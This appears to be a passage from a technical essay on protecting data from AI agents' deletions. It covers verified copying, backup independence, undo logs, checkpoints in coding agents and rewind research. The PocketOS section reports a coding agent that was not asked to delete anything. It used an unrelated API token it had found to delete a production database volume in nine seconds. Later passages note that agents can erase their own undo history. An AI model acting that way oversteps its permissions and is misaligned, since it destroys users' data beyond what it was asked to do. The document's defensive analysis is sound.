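Like the result of a read, a plan can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. If a dry run lists 40 files at 10:00 and the real command searches the folder again at 10:05, the command may delete a 41st file that nobody has looked at. The safe procedure is to save the list with the version of each file, delete only the files on the list, and skip any whose version has changed.

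### When there is too much to read

A record that the agent has read a file shows that it accessed the file, but not that it understood the contents. Claude Code counts some shell commands as reading, including `head`, which normally shows the first ten lines, and `grep`, which shows only the lines that match a search. OpenDev shortens a file of more than 30,000 characters to its first and last 10,000, so the agent sees half of a 40,000-character file. Even after a full read, the harness built by Fan and colleagues can replace old file contents with short placeholders when a conversation grows too long, and the models rarely used the tool for retrieving the contents. The file still counts as read in that session, although the model can no longer see its text.

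With a large folder, the agent may be able to open only a sample. Suppose the folder holds N files, k of them important, and the agent opens n at random. The probability that it misses every important file is

C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The top line counts the samples that contain no important file, and the bottom line counts all possible samples.

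If a folder holds 10,000 files, three of them irreplaceable, and the disk-cleaning agent opens 100 at random, it has a 97% chance of missing all three. It would have to open about 6,300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Finding nothing important in a sample of 100 is also weak evidence that the folder is safe to delete, because even if 290 of the files were important, the sample would miss them all about 5% of the time.

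Sampling is much better at detecting a wrong folder. If half the 10,000 files are important, an agent that opens ten will miss all the important ones only about once in a thousand tries. These figures apply only when the files are chosen at random, so they don't cover an agent that opens the first ten in alphabetical order.

Metadata can improve the odds. Suppose a listing shows that a build program created 9,940 of the files and people created the other 60. The agent can open all 60 and use its remaining 40 reads on the others. If the three irreplaceable files are among those 60, the agent will see them all. But if someone has saved a thesis under the build program's account, the agent has a 99.6% chance of missing it.

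Even an agent that opens the right file may be unable to tell whether the file is safe to delete. A table of numbers that a program can regenerate in a minute looks much the same as one from an experiment that nobody can repeat, and the contents don't show whether another copy exists.

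## Copying before deleting

An agent that cannot tell whether a file matters can still delete it with little risk if a good copy exists somewhere else. Weld and Etzioni's planner archives files for this reason, but it assumes that archiving always succeeds. On a real system, a copy can arrive damaged or vanish in a power cut, so the guard needs a longer procedure:

1. Record the original's version and compute its hash.
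2. Copy the file, under a temporary name, to a separate place, such as another company's storage.
3. Have the receiving system read the stored copy back, compute its hash and compare it with the original's.
4. Wait for the receiving system to confirm that the copy is in durable storage, which keeps its contents through a crash or power cut.
5. Log the file's old location, its version, its hash and the location of the copy.
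6. Delete the original, but only if its version still matches the one from step 1.

If a step fails or no answer comes, the agent keeps the original.

In step 3, the receiving system has to read the copy from storage to compute the hash. Hashing the data as they arrive checks the transmission but not what ended up on the disk. Step 4 is separate because operating systems often hold new data in memory before writing them to disk, so a power cut can erase a copy that a program has already reported as successful. Step 6 is the version check from the previous section.

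Matching hashes show that the original and the copy are identical, but both may be useless. If the original was already corrupt, so is the copy. If a program encrypts the copy and stores the only key on the disk the agent is cleaning, the agent may delete the key too. Restoring a few files from time to time and opening them can reveal such problems.

### What a crash leaves behind

| Moment of the crash | Original | Copy | After restarting, the agent |
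|---|---|---|---|
| During copying | Intact | Missing or partial | Discards the partial copy and starts again |
| Before the hash check | Intact | Complete, but perhaps damaged | Compares the hashes |
| Before the confirmation | Intact | Good, but a power cut may erase it | Requests the confirmation again |
| Between confirmation and deletion | Intact | Good and durable | Checks the version and deletes the original |
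| After deletion | Gone | Good and durable | Has nothing left to do |

Every row has at least one good copy, so a crash at worst wastes some space and causes repeated work. The same is true if the confirmation gets lost, because the agent still has the original and can ask again.

Deleting the original before the copy is complete can lose the data. On a full disk, a program might read a file into memory, delete it from the disk to make room, and then write a compressed version. If the program crashes after deleting the file but before it finishes writing, no complete copy is left.

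An agent can also accidentally delete the original before it has a safe copy. In a Unix shell, `cp a b; rm a` runs the deletion even if the copy fails, whereas `cp a b && rm a` runs it only if `cp` reports success. Even then, the operating system may record the deletion on disk before it writes out the copy, so a power cut can destroy both. An agent that sends the copy and the deletion as two simultaneous tool calls cannot control their order.

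### Sending the file home

Some agents work where nobody can reach the disk, such as on a spacecraft or on a rented server that the provider wipes when the job ends. These agents must send a file home before deleting it, so steps 3 and 4 happen on the receiving machine, across an unreliable link.

The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems, through which NASA, ESA and other agencies set common standards, specifies such an exchange in its File Delivery Protocol (CCSDS, 2020). In the protocol's acknowledged mode, the sender transmits the file's name and size, then the contents in pieces, each with its position in the file. Its last message contains the file's size again and a checksum, a short number computed from the contents. The receiver acknowledges that message and lists any missing pieces, which the sender transmits again. Once the receiver has everything, it computes the checksum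 itself and, if the checksums match, sends a "Finished" message.

A remote agent should delete the original only if the receiver reports in its final message that the data are complete and that it has kept the file. The agent needs the second report because the receiver may instead say that it discarded the file, deliberately or because its storage rejected it, or give no status. The earlier acknowledgement isn't enough because, under the standard, it confirms only that a message arrived, and pieces of the file may still be missing.

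Some permitted settings weaken the check. The two sides can use a null checksum, which passes any file that looks complete, and the receiver can ignore a checksum failure. The protocol's older checksum is a simple sum, so unlike a hash, it stays the same if two four-byte groups swap places. In unacknowledged mode, the receiver does not report missing data, so a sender that deletes the file after transmitting the last piece does so without confirmation that it arrived.

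The standard covers copying and leaves deletion of the original to the spacecraft's operators. The protocol can also carry a request to delete a file, so operators can make that decision on Earth and send the request only after they have archived and opened the copy.

Deletion can also be automatic. NASA JPL's *Ccsds::CfdpManager*, the documentation for a component of the laboratory's F Prime flight software, describes a mode in which the spacecraft regularly checks a folder, sends any new files and deletes each one after a successful transfer. Operators can instead have the software move sent files to an archive folder, but if a move fails, the software deletes the file. Much of the component's code comes from NASA's older transfer software. In a 2023 request about that older software, Hageman asked for a way to move sent files instead of always deleting them, and suggested letting operators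 choose whether to keep or delete a file if the move fails.

That is defensible for a file that has reached Earth, but harder to defend for one that has not. Operators can name a second folder for files whose transfer failed, but if they leave that setting empty, or the move fails, the software deletes those files too, which frees storage on the spacecraft but destroys the only complete copy. A commercial product for exchanging business files is more cautious. According to /n software's *DeleteMode Property*, the program can delete the source file on success, on failure, always or never, and the default is never. If set to delete on success, it waits for a receipt to be delivered first.

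### When the link is down and the disk is full

Spacecraft routinely lose contact, for example when a planet is in the way. CCSDS therefore has the sender freeze its transfers at the end of a contact, save their status and stop the clock that would otherwise time them out. The sender resumes the transfers at the next contact.

Software that does not freeze a transfer may cancel it. According to the manual Ubuntu distributes, ION, another implementation of the protocol, cancels an idle transfer after one day by default. F Prime can do so much sooner. Its default settings, meant for spacecraft near Earth, make it resend the end-of-file message every two seconds and abandon the transfer after ten unanswered attempts. If the file came from a polled folder and operators have set no folder for failures, the file could be deleted after about 20 seconds without a reply. Suspending the transfer before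 the contact ends stops the timers and prevents this.

The rule is harder to follow when the disk is full. The agent can first delete local duplicates of files that home has confirmed receiving, then delete files that a program can regenerate, and then compress what remains. If that isn't enough, it should stop or slow recording new data. The disk-cleaning agent in an office would leave the disk at 95% and report why.

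Refusing to delete can also lose data. A database with no free space can't save new orders, and a probe that stops recording when its storage is full may miss an event that won't happen again. Choosing between old and new data requires judging which is worth more, so the owners should rank file types in advance. The agent can then delete the lowest-ranked files and log each deletion.

Planning makes this choice rarer. If an agent records r gigabytes an hour and the longest expected outage is T hours, it needs at least r × T gigabytes free when the outage begins. For 2 gigabytes an hour and a 12-hour outage, that is 24 gigabytes, or about 48 to allow for one missed contact. The link must also be able to send at least as much data per contact as the agent records between contacts, or the backlog will grow until the disk is full.

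### How much a copy helps

A copy is useful only if it survives the event that destroys the original. A single event that destroys both is called a common-cause failure, and its probability usually matters more than the quality of the copy.

Suppose an agent makes N deletions and a share w of them are mistakes. Let c be the probability that the copy shares the original's fate, and q the probability that an otherwise safe copy fails by itself. The expected number of files permanently lost is

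N × w × (c + (1 − c) × q)

The figures below are illustrative, not measurements. They assume 1,000 deletions, of which 2% are wrong.

| Arrangement | c | q | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copy | – | – | 20 |
| One copy | 10% | 1% | 2.2 |
| One copy on more reliable storage | 10% | 0.1% | 2.0 |
| Two copies in the same place | 10% | 1% each | 2.0 |
| One copy in a better-separated place | 5% | 1% | 1.2 |
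| One fully independent copy | 0% | 1% | 0.2 |

Halving the chance that the original and its copy are lost together nearly halves the losses. Making the storage ten times as reliable, or keeping a second copy beside the first, prevents hardly any losses.

A copy on another continent can still be lost with the original if one password can delete both, or if a program that keeps them synchronised repeats every deletion within seconds. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes a fund with $124 billion whose data Google Cloud deleted by mistake. Keeping copies in more than one region did not prevent the deletion, but the fund recovered because it also had a backup with another company.

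An owner can estimate c for a particular system by listing the events that could destroy the original, such as a disk failure, an unpaid bill, a stolen password or a mistake by the agent, and checking which of them would also destroy the copy. For a guard on an agent, the most important event to check is the agent's own next command. An agent that can add files to the backup store but cannot delete or overwrite them there is less likely to destroy both the original and the copy.

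### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry), an agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers depend on. The agent was part of the coding tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on a storage volume that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway.

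Jer Crane, the founder, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test environment, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do this, it used an API token, which works like a password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes.

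The agent sent one request with the token and the volume's identifier. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action. The written rules against destructive commands had not stopped the agent, a failure that a later section discusses.

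PocketOS had backups, but Railway kept them on the same volume as the data and warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. In the formula, c was 100% for this kind of event. Crane restored the newest backup he could recover, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental offices that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping his clients rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

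A backup on the same volume can still repair a bad edit inside the database, so his argument that it protects against none of the failures that matter is a little too strong. But such a backup does not protect against losing the volume, which is what happened here.

Crane wrote before he knew whether Railway could recover anything. On 27 April he posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data were back, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's statement, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also reports that the customer was running again with all its data. But OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, lists significant data loss. Since Crane and Railway were directly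 involved and agree that the data were recovered, PocketOS probably lost access to its recent data for about three days and then got them back.

According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not a customer sets up any, and the agent's request made the backups look unavailable in the customer's interface. He does not say which copy Railway restored. If it was an offsite one, PocketOS got its data back from an independent copy, but it could not see or restore that copy itself, so it still had the outage.

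Other customers could not count on the same rescue. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume that had disappeared on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API, the interface for programs, was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions through the dashboard, the website that people use. This answer is hard to reconcile with Railway keeping offsite backups for every customer, unless it used them only in exceptional cases.

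Railway therefore had a suitable guard, but it did not cover the route the agent took. In an earlier post, Abdelwahab had published a simplified version of the guard's code, which by default schedules a volume's deletion for later. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions and also delayed the deletion of backups.

Crane and Railway still describe the token differently. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project or environment, and that this one had access to the whole account because the interface did not make the choice clear. He promised to revisit that design. A token restricted to staging would have prevented this deletion if production had its own volume. But the restrictions Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens limit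 where a token works, not what it can do, so they would not have given PocketOS the domains-only token it thought it had.

### How long to keep the copies

If an agent deletes d gigabytes a day and keeps each copy for T days, the backup store eventually holds d × T gigabytes. At 5 gigabytes a day kept for 30 days, that is 150 gigabytes. Copying also takes time. Sending the 50 gigabytes from the disk-cleaning example over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes a little over an hour, during which the disk stays full.

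An agent can save most of this space by not copying files that a program can regenerate, but a thesis someone saved in a cache folder would then have no copy. Storing identical files only once is safer, because the hashes from step 1 show which files are identical.

The copy has to last until somebody notices the mistake. If people discover a share u of the mistakes only after the copies have expired, the expected loss becomes

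N × w × (1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)(1 − u))

If u is 20%, the earlier illustrative figures give a loss of 5.7 files instead of 2.2. With a fully independent copy, the loss is 4.2 files instead of 0.2, so a longer retention period would help more than a better location for the copy.

Forty-eight hours was more than enough for PocketOS because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. It is too short if someone deletes a file at five on a Friday afternoon and nobody notices until Monday, and far too short for accounts that a firm opens once a year. A sensible period depends on how often people use the file, which an agent can estimate from when they last opened it.

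### Data that must not survive

Some deletions are meant to leave no copy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay. If a guard first copies a customer's record to a store with a 90-day retention period, the organisation still holds the data it was asked to erase.

The log from step 5 shows where the copies are. If the backup store can't remove single files, the organisation can keep a list of erased records and delete them again after any restoration, although the data remain in the store until the copies expire. Alternatively, the organisation can encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key to make every copy unreadable at once. The keys must then be exempt from the copying rule, or the guard will save each key before deleting it and the data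 will stay readable. But with this exemption, deleting the wrong key makes every copy of that person's data permanently unreadable.

Files that contain passwords or tokens need an extra step. If an agent copies a file containing a working token before deleting the file, the token stays in the backup store, where other people or programs may find it. Before copying the file, the agent should have the issuer cancel the token. The copy is then harmless, and the guard can treat the file like any other.

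Any exemption from copying can also let an agent bypass the guard. An agent that can skip the copy by labelling a file "personal data" may use the label by mistake, or because the backup disk is full. The person responsible for the data should therefore supply the list of files to erase, and the guard should check the agent's request against it.

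## Undo logs and snapshots

An agent that renames, edits and deletes files for an hour can leave a project broken even if every deleted file has an intact copy. The owner still has to work out what changed and in what order. An undo mechanism records the changes in order and uses that record to restore the files.

A program can reverse its changes by keeping an undo log, which records each change and the information needed to undo it. It can instead take snapshots of the files and restore an earlier one.

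### Three file operations

Suppose an agent working in a research paper's folder renames `draft.tex` to `paper.tex`, changes "10%" to "12%" on line 40, and deletes the 500-megabyte file `data.csv`.

| Operation | Inverse in an undo log | What a snapshot must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Rename `draft.tex` | Rename `paper.tex` to `draft.tex` | The old file names |
| Edit line 40 | Change "12%" on line 40 back to "10%" | The old text of the paper |
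| Delete `data.csv` | Write the file again from saved content | All 500 megabytes |

The inverses of the rename and the edit take up only a few bytes. The inverse of the deletion requires the whole file, so the program has to save the content first. A log entry with only the file's name and the time identifies what is missing but isn't enough to restore it. The quickest way to save the content is to move the file into the log's folder instead of deleting it, which avoids copying but doesn't free any space.

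Undoing an edit can also require the old content. If an agent replaces every "colour" with "color" in a file that contained both spellings, the reverse replacement will also change the words that were already "color". The log has to record the position of each replacement or keep the old text.

Restoring a snapshot doesn't require an inverse for each action, so it works whatever happened in between, even if the agent ran a script that nobody has read. But the snapshot must have been taken before the damage and must include the file. Most systems save space by storing identical content only once. Git, the version-control program that most programmers use, stores each piece of content under its hash, so a second snapshot of an unchanged `data.csv` takes almost no extra space. File systems such as ZFS take a snapshot by leaving the old data in place and writing later changes elsewhere, so a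 new snapshot also takes almost no extra space.

A snapshot, though, like a copy on the same disk, keeps the disk-cleaning agent from freeing any space. An agent that checks disk use after each deletion and sees no change may delete more files, or it may find the snapshot and delete that.

### Linear and selective undo

Let s₀ be the state of the files at the start and fᵢ the i-th operation. After n operations the state is

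sₙ = fₙ(… f₂(f₁(s₀)) …)

Linear undo applies the inverses in reverse order, starting with the inverse of fₙ. Each inverse then acts on the state that its operation left behind, so the undo works as long as nobody else has changed the files. But to reverse operation i, the owner also has to undo the n − i operations after it. If the agent deleted `data.csv` in step 3 and then did forty steps of good work, linear undo can restore the file only by undoing that work too.

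Selective undo reverses only operation i, aiming for the state the files would have reached without it. Applying the inverse of fᵢ to sₙ produces this state if fᵢ commutes with every later operation, meaning their order makes no difference. Deleting `data.csv` commutes with forty later edits to the paper, so restoring the file works. Selective undo fails if the agent noticed the data were missing and drew a chart from made-up numbers, because restoring the file doesn't correct the chart. It also fails if a later step created a new `data.csv`, which the restored file would overwrite.

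Edits by other people cause the same problem. Suppose the agent edits the paper at 10:00, a colleague adds a page at 10:05, and the owner presses undo at 10:10. A program that restores the whole old file will erase the colleague's page. Because undo can destroy work in this way, it needs the version check described earlier. The log should record the file's version just after the agent's change, and the program should restore the old content only if that version is still current.

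If the file has changed since the agent's edit, the program can refuse to undo the edit or try a three-way merge. The merge compares the text before the edit, the text after it and the current text, then removes the agent's changes where nobody has since altered the same lines. For a file that the program can't merge, such as a photograph, it is safer to restore the old content under a new name and let the owner choose which version to keep. The program should also log the undo so that the owner can reverse it.

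### Undo before language models

Interlisp, a programming system of the 1970s, kept a history of what the programmer had typed, and its UNDO command could reverse any entry, not just the latest. Undoing entries from newest to oldest reliably restored the old values, but undoing one from the middle could have odd effects if later entries depended on it. UNDO worked only for changes made through special functions that saved the old value first, so it could not reverse changes a program made through the ordinary functions.

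In 1994 the cognitive scientist Donald Norman wrote that people should be able to trace and undo what an agent had done for them. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an undo system for email server operators. The operator rewinds the server to a time before the mistake and repairs the fault, and the system then replays what users did in the meantime. An operator whose faulty filter had discarded messages for two days could recover them without losing the other mail from those days. Because replay can change what users have already seen, the system has to explain the differences to them.

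Rewind, repair and replay gives much the same result as selective undo without needing an inverse for each operation, but it requires a complete record of every request made to the system. An email server can keep this record because every request goes through it, but a folder that people edit with a dozen programs has no such record.

### OpenDev's log and its second repository

OpenDev, Bui's coding agent, uses both methods. Its operation log covers every file that the agent's tools create, modify or delete. Each entry holds the type of operation, the file's path, the time, a unique identifier and the file's content before the change. The undo command is linear, which means it reverses the most recent entry. It deletes a file that the agent created, or restores the previous content of one that the agent modified or deleted.

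None of the log's fields holds the file's content after the change, so the log alone can't show whether somebody has edited the file since. If the agent creates an empty `notes.txt` and the owner then writes in it, an undo that relies only on the log will delete the owner's notes.

OpenDev keeps the log in memory and discards the oldest entry once there are more than 50. Bui reports that users rarely go back further than about a dozen operations, so the cap has not been a problem in practice. That is plausible for someone correcting code as the agent writes it. But a disk-cleaning agent can delete 60 files in a minute, and the undo command could not then restore the first ten. OpenDev also writes the log to a file on disk, but if that fails, it records the failure and lets the agent continue. Blocking all deletions until the log works again would be more cautious.

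The log doesn't record changes the agent makes through the shell. For example, running `npm install` to install code libraries can rewrite a project's list of library versions. OpenDev therefore keeps a git repository separate from the project's own, hidden in the user's home folder, and records the state of the whole project there at every step that modifies files. To undo a step, it compares the current files with the recorded state and restores the ones that differ. This would bring back a `paper.tex` that the agent had deleted with `rm`, if an earlier snapshot included it.

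Snapshots omit the files that the project tells git to ignore, because the hidden repository copies the project's ignore list. Programmers use that list for files that a build program can regenerate, but also for passwords and for data too large to share. A scheduled cleanup also removes unused content after seven days, so an owner who returns after two weeks away may find that the older snapshots are gone.

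### What other coding agents save

Several makers of coding agents offer a similar feature called checkpoints. Google's *Checkpointing* describes the version in Gemini CLI. When the user approves a tool that modifies files, the program first commits the whole project to a hidden git repository and saves the conversation and the tool call. Restoring a checkpoint reverts all the project's files, brings back the conversation and proposes the same tool call again. It would also undo any edits a colleague had made in the same folder since the checkpoint.

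Claude Code instead makes a checkpoint at each user prompt and saves only files that its own editing tools change, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, which is for people building their own agents on the same software, names three such tools: Write, Edit and NotebookEdit. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, also uses a hidden repository but discards it when the session ends, according to Kiro's *Checkpointing*.

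| Agent | What it saves | What it leaves out | How long it keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files changed by its editing tools | Shell changes, most edits by subagents, most edits by other people or sessions | The last 100 checkpoints, for about 30 days by default |
| Gemini CLI | The whole project, before a file-modifying tool runs | Files outside the project | No limit given |
| Kiro | Files modified during the session | Files outside the working folder | Until the session ends |
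| OpenDev | The whole project, at each step that modifies files | Ignored files, files outside the project | Unused content for seven days |

Subagents are extra copies of the agent that work on part of a task. Claude Code also doesn't restore files it reaches through a link, but it tells the user how many it skipped.

The most important gap is in undoing shell commands. A coding agent usually deletes a file by running `rm`, and Anthropic warns that rewinding in Claude Code can't undo changes made that way, so its checkpoints work well for bad edits but poorly for deletions. Gemini CLI can restore a file the agent deleted through the shell if an earlier checkpoint contains it, but only as the file was at that checkpoint. Anthropic advises users to keep using version control such as git for permanent history.

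Some agents leave checkpoints off by default, so a user who discovers the setting after losing a file has no checkpoint to restore it from. Gemini CLI and Tabnine's coding agent both do this, and Tabnine's checkpointing "will silently fail" if git is not installed. Hermes Agent now leaves checkpoints off too. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that most users never use the rollback command and that stored snapshots take up a lot of space over time. Those are reasonable grounds for a product default, but low use is a weak argument against any kind of backup, since few people need one on a given day.

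### When the agent rewinds its own work

In these products, a person decides when to restore an earlier state. Nobody is watching an agent that works overnight, so researchers have begun to give agents the undo command. Someone must then decide what the agent should remember about the work it has undone.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the conversation and the files together each time the agent calls its language model. An agent that is stuck can ask for a list of up to 80 earlier checkpoints, pick one and write a note about what went wrong. The program restores the files and conversation to that checkpoint, adds the note and lets the agent continue. It takes the earlier replies and results from its log instead of running the old commands again.

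They tested the system on 82 long engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. After each attempt, they told the agent only the first requirement it had failed, and a run ended after five consecutive failures on the same requirement. The alternatives were continuing from the current state, starting over with notes on past failures, and continuing with a small monitoring model that blocked actions it classified as unsafe.

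| Strategy | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Carry on with a monitor | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Rewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Starting again also undoes the damage, so it is the fair comparison for rewinding. Rewinding beat it by 9.8 percentage points with the larger model and 8.1 with the smaller one, though the smaller model's gain was not statistically significant. On another set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the completion rate was 83.1% with rewinding, 78.7% with carrying on and 70.8% with starting again. Zhuang and colleagues put no limit on time or tokens and don't report how much time, how many tokens or how much storage rewinding used.

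The monitor's poor result with the larger model shows the risk of careless prevention, but it is weak evidence about prevention in general. The tests measured whether the agent finished its task and gave no credit for avoiding harm. Also, whenever the monitor crashed or gave an unreadable answer, it blocked the action.

In one task, an agent had to repair a program for astronomical images without changing six deliberately damaged test files. It ran a tool with the wrong setting, and the tool overwrote the six files with repaired versions. The agent that carried on made new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals. The agent that started again recovered the original files each time but lost its repairs to the program, and it failed 26 times. The agent with rewind went back to just before the mistake, kept its repairs and used the right setting.

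Removing parts of the system showed how much the combination matters. All of these figures are for GPT-5.4.

| What the system restored or kept | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Files and conversation, with the note | 87.8% |
| Files only, with the note | 65.9% |
| Files and conversation, without the note | 51.2% |
| Conversation only, with the note | 43.9% |

The completion rate without any rewind was 62.2%, so two of these partial versions did worse than no undo at all. If the program restores only the conversation, the agent wrongly believes the files are still in their earlier state. If it restores everything but keeps no note, the agent can repeat the same mistake until the five-failure rule ends the run.

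Claude Code's menu lets the user restore the code, the conversation or both. A user who restores both can supply the missing note by rewording the prompt, but a developer who adds the same function to an unattended agent has to supply the note some other way.

A rewind can also destroy files. The system doesn't save anything it classes as a secret, so it can't restore a password file that the agent has deleted. It doesn't save caches and build folders either, and it deletes them when it restores a checkpoint, on the assumption that a program can regenerate them. This would also delete any irreplaceable file that someone had saved in a cache folder, such as a thesis.

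### Deciding what to remember

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, are stricter about what an agent carries over from an abandoned attempt to the next one. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent deletes some old logs, discovers that `cache` is a link to a folder of photographs, and then rolls back. It should remember where `cache` leads, but the rollback has restored the logs, so an agent that still believes it deleted them will leave the disk full.

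The system keeps a separate memory with four parts: the goal, facts about the environment, a history of past attempts and an analysis of the latest failure. This memory leaves out the agent's current situation, which the agent has to take from the restored checkpoint. The agent can request a rollback, but a reviewer, which is another call to the same language model, decides whether to grant it. The reviewer also checks the agent's progress every four to eight steps without a request. If it approves a rollback, further calls choose a checkpoint early enough to escape the problem and late enough to save most of the work.

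They compared this method with five others on household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require web searches and files. Averaged over the three, it succeeded in 47.0% of tasks with the model Qwen3-14B (against 43.9% for the best competing method), 69.4% with DeepSeek-V3 (against 62.9%) and 76.5% with Qwen3.8-27B (against 73.5%). Another method beat it in one of the nine combinations of model and task type, the questions with Qwen3.8-27B.

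On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, the agent succeeded in 70.5% of cases with memory but no rollback, 69.4% with rollback but without being passed the memory, and 76.8% with both. The full system made 9.9 extra model calls per task, compared with 8.1 for memory alone, and the agent took 42 steps instead of 37. Most of the extra calls therefore came from the reviewing rather than the rollback.

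Rolling back to the wrong checkpoint can cancel the benefit. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 71.6% of the science tasks when it always went back to the start, 75.6% when it never rolled back, and 79.7% with the full method. The choice of checkpoint made little difference with the weakest model.

Yu and colleagues could restore most of their simulated worlds by resetting them and repeating the agent's earlier actions. Nobody can reset a company's disk to last Monday and run the week again. Only in the tasks with files did they have to restore a real folder, and there the gains over the best competitor were 1.3 and 2.6 points with the two models on which the method won. (Effects outside the machine, which neither system can reverse, are the subject of the next section.)

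### Undoing what an agent has learned

Some agents keep notes from one conversation to the next, and a wrong note can do damage for months. If an agent has recorded that "everything in `/data/old` is disposable", restoring one deleted folder won't stop it from deleting the next.

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's entire long-term memory each time the agent writes to it. A user can then ask in ordinary words to restore the memory as it was before a particular update. The program searches short descriptions of the saved versions, ranks the matches and restores the best one. It does not restore files.

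The tests showed an agent a long series of conversations, then asked it to answer questions as if it had never seen the later ones. With Llama-3.1-8B on one set of conversations, telling the model to ignore the later material scored 2.3% on a measure of how closely its answers matched the correct ones. Searching the memory for relevant passages scored 28.9%, and restoring the memory's old version scored 36.1%. On a second set, the figures were 0.8%, 35.5% and 53.8%. The instruction to forget did almost nothing, so anyone who corrects an agent should remove the bad note rather than just contradict it.

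The weak point is finding the right version. On the first set of conversations, the program picked exactly the right one 20.5% of the time, compared with 12.0% for the best simpler search. Because it discards every version later than the one it restores, choosing a version that is too early also deletes the right one. Showing the user the top few candidates before restoring would help, and keeping the later versions would let the user undo a wrong choice.

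Su and colleagues give no figures for overhead, but saving everything at every write adds up. If each write adds m kilobytes to the memory and the program stores every snapshot in full, n writes take

m × n(n + 1) / 2

kilobytes. A thousand notes of one kilobyte each would need about 500 megabytes of snapshots, whereas a log of the changes would need one.

### Who may delete the history

OpenDev, Gemini CLI and Hermes Agent all keep their snapshots in the user's home folder. An agent's shell commands normally run under the user's account, so they can delete the snapshots unless something else restricts them. An agent trying to free disk space might do this by mistake, because a hidden folder with gigabytes of oddly named files can look like junk. Hermes Agent stores the history of all its projects in one repository, so a single command could delete all of it.

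An agent can also lose the undo history without deleting it. In OpenDev, for example, 50 further changes push a deletion out of the log. Claude Code's limit of 100 checkpoints is safer in this respect because only a user prompt creates a new checkpoint. The user can therefore still restore the state from before the last prompt, however many edits the agent has made since, at least for files that its editing tools changed.

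As with a backup store, the agent should therefore be able to add to the history but not delete or overwrite anything in it. On one machine, this requires a separate program that writes the snapshots under an account the agent can't use. An agent with administrator rights can get around that, so valuable data need a history on another machine. A restore should also save the current state first, which ChronoMem's rollback does not do.

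Old snapshots will fill the disk unless they are deleted. The owner can set a minimum age and let the separate program delete anything older. If space runs out sooner, the program should prompt the owner or block further deletions by the agent. If it deletes the oldest snapshots without the owner's approval, an agent that fills the disk will erase its own undo history.

### Whether undo makes people careless

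A person who knows that undo is available may approve a command without reading it, and an agent may try things that it would otherwise have checked. How much this matters depends on how often undo works. If it reverses a share p of mistakes, the owner still comes out ahead unless the number of mistakes grows by a factor of more than

1 / (1 − p)

If undo can reverse 90% of mistakes, mistakes would have to increase tenfold to cancel its benefit, but if it can reverse only 50%, they would only have to double. A checkpoint function that misses shell commands could well be near 50% for deletions. The danger is greatest for users who believe that undo covers everything.

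The evidence on whether undo makes agents careless is indirect. The taxi agent of Sorstkins and colleagues kept making illegal moves while rollback reversed them. It hadn't become more careless, but it had no reason to improve. In the science tasks of Yu and colleagues, agents averaged at most 1.3 rollbacks per task out of a possible 20, but a reviewer had to approve each request. Nous Research says that most users never roll back, which suggests that they don't rely on the feature much. It gives no figures, and the remark doesn't show whether users read commands less closely because they can roll back.

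A direct test would give the same agent the same tasks with and without undo and count its destructive actions. Zhuang and colleagues ran both conditions but counted completed tasks instead.

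## Actions whose effects cannot simply be undone

Restoring a snapshot brings back only what the snapshot contains. Suppose an agent deletes a folder, pays an invoice and emails a colleague a report that includes a password. Restoring the disk brings back the folder, but the supplier still has the money and the colleague still has the password. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) explains that restoring an agent from a checkpoint can combine states from different times. For example, the agent's restored state may date from before the payment, while the bank account still reflects it.

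The agent may then pay the invoice again, because the restore has also erased its memory of the first payment. Payment services can reject a duplicate if both requests carry the same identifier, but a language model may write the request slightly differently the second time. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep data from one task to the next, that the retry then becomes a new request and the payment goes out twice. To prevent this, the harness can log each outside action and its result somewhere the restore doesn't touch. When the agent tries to pay again, the harness returns the logged result without sending another payment.

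### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* adds a fourth class to the reversible, compensable and irreversible actions introduced earlier, for actions that leave the world outside the agent unchanged.

| Class | Definition | Examples |
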